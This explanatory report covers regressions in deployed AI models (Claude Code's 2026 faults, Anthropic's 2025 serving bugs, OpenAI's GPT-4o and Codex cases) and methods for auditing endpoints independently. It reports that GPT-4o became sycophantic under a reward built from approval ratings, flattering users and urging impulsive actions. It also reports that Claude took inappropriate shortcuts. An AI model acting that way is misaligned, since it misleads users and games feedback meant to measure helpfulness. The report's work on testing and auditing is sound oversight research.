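Outsiders can show that a served model has changed, but usually only the company that runs it can find out why. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several regressions that their tests missed. Outsiders can check little in these accounts, and the companies give few figures for how much worse the answers became.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

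In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers thought Claude had become worse at following instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code:

| Change | In effect | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
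| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. A message in the program announced the change, and later versions made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default after five weeks.

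The caching bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a programming error, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The repeated clearing also made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have read from the cache, which Anthropic thinks used up some customers' allowances faster.

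This bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One experiment changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

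Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the related code needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code to check, and it does not report how often Opus 4.7 wrongly flags sound code.

Anthropic added the length limit to offset Opus 4.7's wordiness. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

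The earlier tests may have been too small to detect a 3% drop, which a test with 200 tasks could easily miss. Anthropic does not report the size of its evaluations, a confidence interval for the drop, or how many combinations of lines and evaluations it tried. If it tried enough, one could show a 3% drop by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, though both presumably attempted the same tasks. Removing the line was sensible even on uncertain evidence, because its only benefit was shorter text.

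### Why the complaints looked random

Each change affected different people at different times. The lower default effort affected users who hadn't changed the setting, while the caching bug affected only those who returned to a session after a long break, so two developers using the same model on the same day could disagree about whether it had got worse.

Of the three faults, only the effort change and the caching bug overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. None was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code between 10 and 16 April. The length limit then arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who got worse code had good reason to blame the new model.

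Averages would have hidden much of this. Suppose that 10% of sessions resume after an hour and that the bug raises their failure rate from 20% to 35%. The overall failure rate would rise by only 1.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

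Other changes added to the confusion. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours in late March and had changed how long Claude Code stored earlier text. Customers who were already reaching their limits sooner quickly suspected that Anthropic was also saving money on the model. Anthropic denied this and, in its postmortem, attributed the regressions to mistakes, but outsiders can't check its account.

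### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Engineers call this kind of test an ablation. If P is the full system prompt, the effect of line i is:

effect of removing line i = S(P without line i) − S(P)

A positive result means that the model does better without the line. Anthropic writes that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it alone to an empty prompt might not have revealed the problem. Ablation can miss a harmful line when another line causes the same harm, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the score hardly changes. Removing lines in groups as well as one at a time helps to find such pairs.

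xAI had used the same method in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok reinforced hate speech in users' conversations on X. An update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that ablations had identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, which sounds harmless. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it followed hateful posts instead of declining to respond.

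A failure as blatant as Grok's might show up in a few dozen answers, but detecting a small drop in coding quality takes far more. Detecting a 3-point drop when 10% of results flip takes 690 tasks. Running those tasks with and without one new line in the prompt takes about 1,400 runs, which would cost $7,000 to $21,000 at the $5 to $15 Bhardwaj assumes for a complex agent run. Testing each line of a 40-line prompt separately would take 41 versions of the prompt and about 28,000 runs, and allowing for the extra false alarms from 40 comparisons would take even more.

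If a single line is responsible, searching by halves takes much less work. The tester removes half the lines, checks whether the score recovers, and then divides the half that contains the fault. Six rounds are enough for 40 lines, for a total of about 4,800 runs including those on the full prompt. Testing each line before adding it takes even less work.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

The Claude Code faults did not affect the API. In contrast, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes earlier faults, from August and September 2025, that came from the servers: misrouted requests, corrupted output and an error in how software chose the next token.

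The routing fault began on 5 August. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

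The fault misrouted 0.8% of requests, so an ordinary benchmark had little chance of revealing it. Even if every misrouted request had failed, overall success would have dropped by only 0.8 points, and a benchmark would need about 9,700 items to detect that if 10% of results flip. The test requests would also have to go through the faulty router, because tests sent directly to a correctly configured server would pass however many customers were affected.

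The corrupted output began on 25 August. A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic fixed the problem on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

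The fault in token selection was harder to find. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. It used an approximate method to find them quickly, assuming that any mistakes would affect only the least probable candidates. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

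An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added the workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which other operations ran nearby and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

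Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not revealed the problem. One reason Anthropic gives, which applies especially to agents, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can pass. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing change.

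The first public explanation covered only part of the problem. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes the status notice, which described 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and attributed it to an update to the serving software that Anthropic had since reversed. After that period ended, Sonnet 4 was still producing corrupted output for several days, and the other two faults were also still active.

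Afterwards, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems. These might not have caught the faults that appeared in Claude Code seven months later, because a test that calls the model directly does not run Claude Code.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

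The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, including evaluations of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it didn't require models to pass a test of sycophancy before release. OpenAI decided to trust the user trial over the testers' impressions.

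There was good reason to distrust that trial because the update's training had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's user trials count those same ratings, along with preferences between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are better for the user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concludes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

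OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. OpenAI tested the final model, which included all of these changes, and still missed the problem. To catch it, OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy, for example by checking whether the model changes a correct answer when the user disagrees. OpenAI did not report in either post how much more often the updated model flattered people, so outsiders cannot judge how large a test it would have needed.

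A habit can also build up over several versions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time. Users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. No evaluation had failed, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer did little harm.

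OpenAI found the cause by counting words in different settings. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times as high as in all other responses. The reward used to train this personality favoured answers with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Training applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the pattern had spread to responses without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it showed the pattern too.

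### The Codex complaints that nobody fully explained

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had become worse around the release of the gpt-5-codex model on 15 September. Neither OpenAI's product metrics nor its staff's use of Codex showed a clear problem, but the company assigned engineers to investigate full time for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the engineers found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline.

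The team found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. Codex summarizes long conversations to make room for new text, and its performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found two extra newline characters in the model's input and concluded that these made no difference.

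Some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. More sessions were long enough to need summaries, and users were connecting more outside tools. A developer whose project had grown could get worse results from an unchanged model. The investigation only partly supports this explanation, because the team does not estimate how many complaints it accounts for.

One fault remained after the investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by Fitch, an outside developer, traces it to a release on 1 October 2025. A security feature deleted settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. Then, on some machines, programs started by Codex used much slower methods without giving an error. Fitch measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI merged a fix in January 2026, one day after Fitch reported the cause.

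The team had tested every version of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43. The slowdown depended on how the user had installed the libraries, so tests on a standard machine could pass. However, the fault cannot explain complaints from September, and it slowed the tools without directly changing the model's answers. Most of the original complaints therefore still have no established cause.

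### What complaints can show

Users may think a model has got worse when it has not. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to an impressive tool and notice its flaws more. Users may also give the model harder work as they come to trust it. A viral post can then lead others to blame an update for ordinary mistakes. Willison notes that complaints about lower quality are often unfounded.

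A popular claim in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse had little support. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark that tests whether models invent facts, announced on 12 April that the model's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called it "nerfed". The comparison was unsound because the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, calculated that the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer. VentureBeat does not explain why the first run's score on those six tasks differs from its published total of 83.3%. By 12 April, Anthropic had already corrected the effort setting and the caching bug, and it had not yet added the length limit.

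Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, presented stronger evidence from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude reasoned less, stopped early more often and became more likely to edit code before studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that one of the changes Laurenzo cited only hid reasoning from view. Hiding reasoning could distort an estimate of how much Claude reasoned, but it would not make the model stop early.

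Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny pointed to a 9 February change that let the model adapt how much it reasoned, but the postmortem does not discuss it, so the explanation for the February decline is incomplete. Laurenzo's logs also came from particular projects, and a change in the work could account for some of the difference.

A complaint is much more useful when engineers can trace it to a session. In the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the model felt like GPT-5.3. A reply asked users to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send its session ID. During the 2025 Codex investigation, a similar reporting tool let engineers trace a bad answer to the exact hardware that produced it.

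Developers' reports since May 2026 contain much less detail. On 15 May, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, and on 17 May it declared the problem solved, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The notice gives no cause, but aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a second-hand account, reports that the head of Codex blamed two bugs. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced another investigation, into a possible API problem, and also named no cause.

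### Which tests would have caught these faults

For each fault, the table lists a test that would probably have revealed it and that test's main drawback. These tests were chosen with hindsight, and a team that does not know what will go wrong has to choose from a much longer list.

| Fault | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower effort | Let some users try the new default and ask about hard tasks | A delay of perhaps a few weeks |
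| Caching bug | Simulate an hour's break, then check that later reasoning stays in the conversation | A short automated test, with no grading |
| Length limit | Run coding tasks with and without the new line | About 1,400 runs for a 3-point drop |
| Misrouted requests | Check in the logs that each request reached the right type of server | Little computing, but detailed logs |
| Corrupted output | Search answers for characters from unexpected scripts | Very little, apart from checking false alarms |
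| Wrong token selection | Compare the fast method with an exact one at many batch sizes | Engineers' time and some computing |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Score whether answers give in to or flatter the user | Writing the test and validating the judge |
| Goblins | Compare word frequencies between versions and personalities | Someone to read a long list of harmless changes |
| Codex's slow tools | Run the same program inside and outside Codex on varied machines | Maintaining many machine setups |

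Several of the tests that need the fewest resources check a fact about the software, such as which server handled a request or whether the conversation still contains earlier reasoning, instead of grading answers. Such a check can find a fault that affects one request in a thousand, because a single clear violation is enough. Finding the same fault with a quality score would take many thousands of answers. But these checks work only for properties that somebody thought to specify, so they could not have found the length limit's effect on code.

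A company can catch more unexpected faults if its staff use the same version of the product as its customers. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public Codex setup while it investigated the complaints, and Anthropic promised after its investigation to have a larger share of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. This takes little computing, but staff have less chance to try new features, and they may not use the product as customers do. Anthropic also promised to release risky changes gradually, which limits how many people a fault reaches. A gradual release would have helped with GPT-4o only if OpenAI had also changed what it measured, because the users in its small trial had liked the model.

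## Independent audits of model behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own faults and chose what to publish about them. In an independent audit, someone outside the company, such as a researcher, customer or regulator, runs the tests. Their access largely determines what they can establish.

### Levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
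| Text only | Whether answers differ from a reference, and how good they are | Why they differ |
| Token probabilities | Much smaller changes, from fewer requests | Why they happened, and whether users would notice |
| A fixed snapshot | How an old version compares with a new one on tests written today | Whether a hosted snapshot has really stayed the same |
| Full weights | Repeatable results, and the effect of changing precision or settings | What prompts and software the provider adds |
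| Change logs and test results | When something changed and what the company's own tests found | Anything the company left out |

One kind of access does not replace another. An auditor with the full weights of Opus 4.6 could not have found Claude Code's caching bug, because the bug was in the harness. A log of software changes would have shown the day the bug was introduced, but not how much worse the answers became.

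Researchers call text-only access "black-box" and full access "white-box", but they use "grey-box" for different kinds of access in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, without the weights. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to. Outside researchers often have only text, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

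### Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Text is enough for an audit of identity, which asks whether an endpoint serves the model it names. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, for example, and can save money by compressing the weights without telling customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy:

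1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a copy of the published weights, using the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. With P for answers from the trusted copy and Q for answers from the endpoint:

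distance = avg k(P, P′) + avg k(Q, Q′) − 2 × avg k(P, Q)

4. Draw both sets of answers from the trusted copy 1,000 times and calculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If the endpoint serves the same model, an answer from the copy and an answer from the endpoint should also match at about 12 positions, which makes the distance close to zero. If they match at only 9 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

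In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but its power varied widely. It almost always detected 4-bit compression of Llama-3.1 8B but detected 8-bit compression of the same model only 8% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged 11 (35%), including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Each test cost less than $1.

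The other 20 endpoints may not all have served unaltered weights. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization. The test was also less sensitive here than in the main simulations, because most providers return text instead of tokens, so the researchers had to compare individual characters.

A failed test does not prove that a provider swapped the model. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also less varied than they should have been. A provider that ignored the requested temperature could produce this result even with the right weights. A difference in the template that wraps the user's message can also cause a failed test. Together AI later adopted one that includes the current date, so an auditor would have to use the same template to avoid a false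 alarm.

The distance is also only a rough guide to quality. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints.

### Auditing resold access

Many people use closed models through relays, services that resell access to several companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presented a cheaper test for this market. The test relies on patterns in models' arbitrary choices. When asked to pick a number at random, for instance, each model picks certain numbers more often than others.

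The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and counts how often the relay gives each answer. For each question, a chi-squared test compares these counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. The Cauchy combination test then turns the five p-values into one:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p_j)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T) / π

A single revealing question can dominate the result. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four each have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. This is useful because two models may give similar answers to most questions.

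Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 recent models. When an endpoint served the right model, the average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6. For most substitutions it was between 0.0001 and 0.001, and for the hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, it was about 0.005. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in their cost analysis. Collecting the reference answers cost at most $0.96, and the auditor can reuse them.

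For those four models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the 16 models that might be answering. Only one of those 16 is the model the provider claims to serve, so the average would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8%.

More seriously, harmless settings can trigger the test. It flagged GPT-6 Sol in every audit when the prompt included an added persona or a long neutral text, even though the model was the right one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was flagged less often, in at most 31% of audits after minor changes. *AgentProv* (2026) also warns that a provider's system prompt can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It proposes comparing which tools a model chooses, and its test rejected all 630 pairs of different models.

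Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model a relay has substituted and how often. In simulations that reused stored answers, ten answers per question were enough to pick the right substitute from 15 candidates 99.9% of the time. When half the requests went to another model, the estimated share was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question. They did not test live relays, so they have no estimate of how many relays substitute models.

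Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested real services in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and examined 24 endpoints from three of these resellers. A tool that compares answers with those of known models matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to a different model from the one advertised. Some of these mismatches look like cheating, such as GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

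Four of the 11, however, pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to do that deliberately, so the tool may have confused related models. Its false alarm rate was 3% in a controlled test, but that test included only three endpoints that served the requested model. Zhang and colleagues say a match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

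Their results also show that an audit of a model's identity cannot replace an audit of its quality. The tool recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% through Google, for unknown reasons. In contrast, Qwen2.5-7B apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini at one reseller but scored only 1.7 points lower on graduate-level science questions, so a quality test using only those questions could easily have missed the swap.

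### Why closed models are harder to check

An auditor can download an open-weight model and run a copy that the provider does not control. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, so the auditor can detect whether a reseller's model differs from the developer's but cannot confirm that the developer is serving the model it tested before release.

Reference answers can also go out of date. If OpenAI changed its serving software after an auditor stored them, an honest reseller would start to fail the audit. Auditors of closed models should therefore collect answers from the developer's and the reseller's endpoints over the same days. To check the developer itself, they can compare its current answers with its earlier ones, which reveals changes but not whether the original model was the right one.

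More direct proof requires the provider's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses secure hardware that could certify which model is running. Cryptographic proofs are another option but are currently far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3 8B.

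### A protocol for auditing quality

Suppose an auditor suspects that a new version writes worse code than the old one when the prompt limits the length of its comments. The following steps would make the result hard to dismiss:

1. Fix the hypothesis, threshold and analysis in advance. The auditor might predict that the new version solves at least 3 percentage points fewer tasks, and plan a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level on about 700 tasks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria before anyone sees results, so that the auditor cannot fit the conclusion to the data.
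2. Keep some tasks private. A developer could otherwise train on them, deliberately or by accident. Tasks sent to a hosted model reach the provider's servers, however, so they are fully private only until their first use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on them. They also suggest adding marked data that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the test.
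3. Interleave the versions, sending tasks to the old and new ones in random order over the same days.
4. Record the dates and settings of every run. Gao and colleagues published the dates on which they queried each endpoint. Fan and colleagues recommend attaching an exact model version and a test date to every published score.
5. Repeat an unchanged control. An open model on the auditor's own machine is a good choice, because its weights cannot change. If its score moves by more than noise would explain, something in the auditor's own harness or grading has probably changed. The old version needs a null test too.
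6. Publish the result of every task, so that others can count the flips and try a different analysis. For private tasks, the auditor can publish results under code numbers and release the text when the task is no longer in use. Some material should stay private for longer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI summarizes its advice, favours openness about methods but would withhold data on subjects such as biological weapons.
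7. Let the provider reply before publication. It may know of a fault in the test or a setting that explains the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers, while leaving the conclusions to the auditor.

The reply should come after the auditor has collected the data. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

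### Obstacles

Auditors can permanently lose the chance to compare models when a provider withdraws access. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while Gao and colleagues were collecting answers, which left them with data for one model on one set of prompts. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed before the researchers finished writing. Auditors can reuse saved answers, but only for questions they have already asked. Developers could help by keeping old snapshots available to auditors after withdrawing them from customers.

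Access rules are another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues say some security research requires breaking a company's terms of use, and they want legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that rate limits can also prevent an auditor from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

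An identity test costs cents, but Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of a company's safety practices, lasting weeks or a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements might cost $1 million or more. These audits cover much more than regressions, but few outside groups could pay for one after every update.

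A provider could also recognize an auditor's requests and send them to a better model. The test by Miao and colleagues seems especially easy to spot, since it repeats five odd questions 50 times each. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes detection harder by using natural questions and asking each only once. However, this method needs a local copy of the model and its token probabilities, so it does not work for closed models. For those, an auditor can send realistic tasks through ordinary customer accounts. A special account from the developer might be faster and cheaper, but the auditor would not know whether customers get the same service.

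The evidence for this kind of cheating comes mostly from researchers' own simulations, which show that it is possible but not how common it is.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part voluntarily and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They recommend that payment never depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that auditors disclose their financial ties. They also want research into other funding sources, such as insurers, regulators or an industry levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies contribute to a common fund.

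They argue largely from examples in other industries, including the failures of financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They acknowledge that there is little evidence about which payment model works best. Several work for organizations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits.

Researchers who aren't paid by providers can also have conflicts of interest. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers behind Model Equality Testing, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The team also released more than a million of the answers it collected, so readers can check the verdicts themselves.

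### Why developers do not disclose every change

Developers have some good reasons for keeping details private. Fully describing a change could reveal trade secrets, and explaining a new defence against misuse could help people get around it. Privacy law and export controls also restrict what companies may share. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, so they want auditors to see it under secrecy agreements. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out its member companies' approach, supports outside assessments "where appropriate".

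Large services also change so often that publicly announcing every server update would make the important notices hard to find. A less defensible reason for not announcing changes may be that admitting a fault can bring bad publicity.

These arguments justify withholding the details of a change, but they are weak reasons for hiding that it happened. A developer could publish the date, the models affected and which part changed, such as the weights or the system prompt, without explaining how the change works. With only that information, customers would know when to rerun their tests.

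### Duties to test again after an update

The main rules in this area are in the European Union. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, roughly those capable of serious harm on a large scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must go through the chapter's risk management process before releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an existing one.

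Brundage and colleagues report that signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

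These duties would probably not have covered most of the regressions that users noticed. The process addresses safety and security risks, so a model could write worse code or thinner explanations without triggering it. Coverage also depends on what counts as a significant update. A single line in a system prompt can change a model's answers, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. They propose that every audit state which model version and configuration it covers, and that its conclusions lapse when either changes materially.

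Other efforts provide methods and tests but do not require developers to retest. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations that uses data developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

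Public trackers cover other parts of the problem. One, stampr-AI, checks APIs for changes in a model's fingerprint, much as Chauvin and colleagues did for 189 endpoints. Others, such as AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, grade companies' safety policies and practices. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would list each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions and update them after material changes. To help detect regressions, this tracker would also need to show scores from the same tasks before and after each update.
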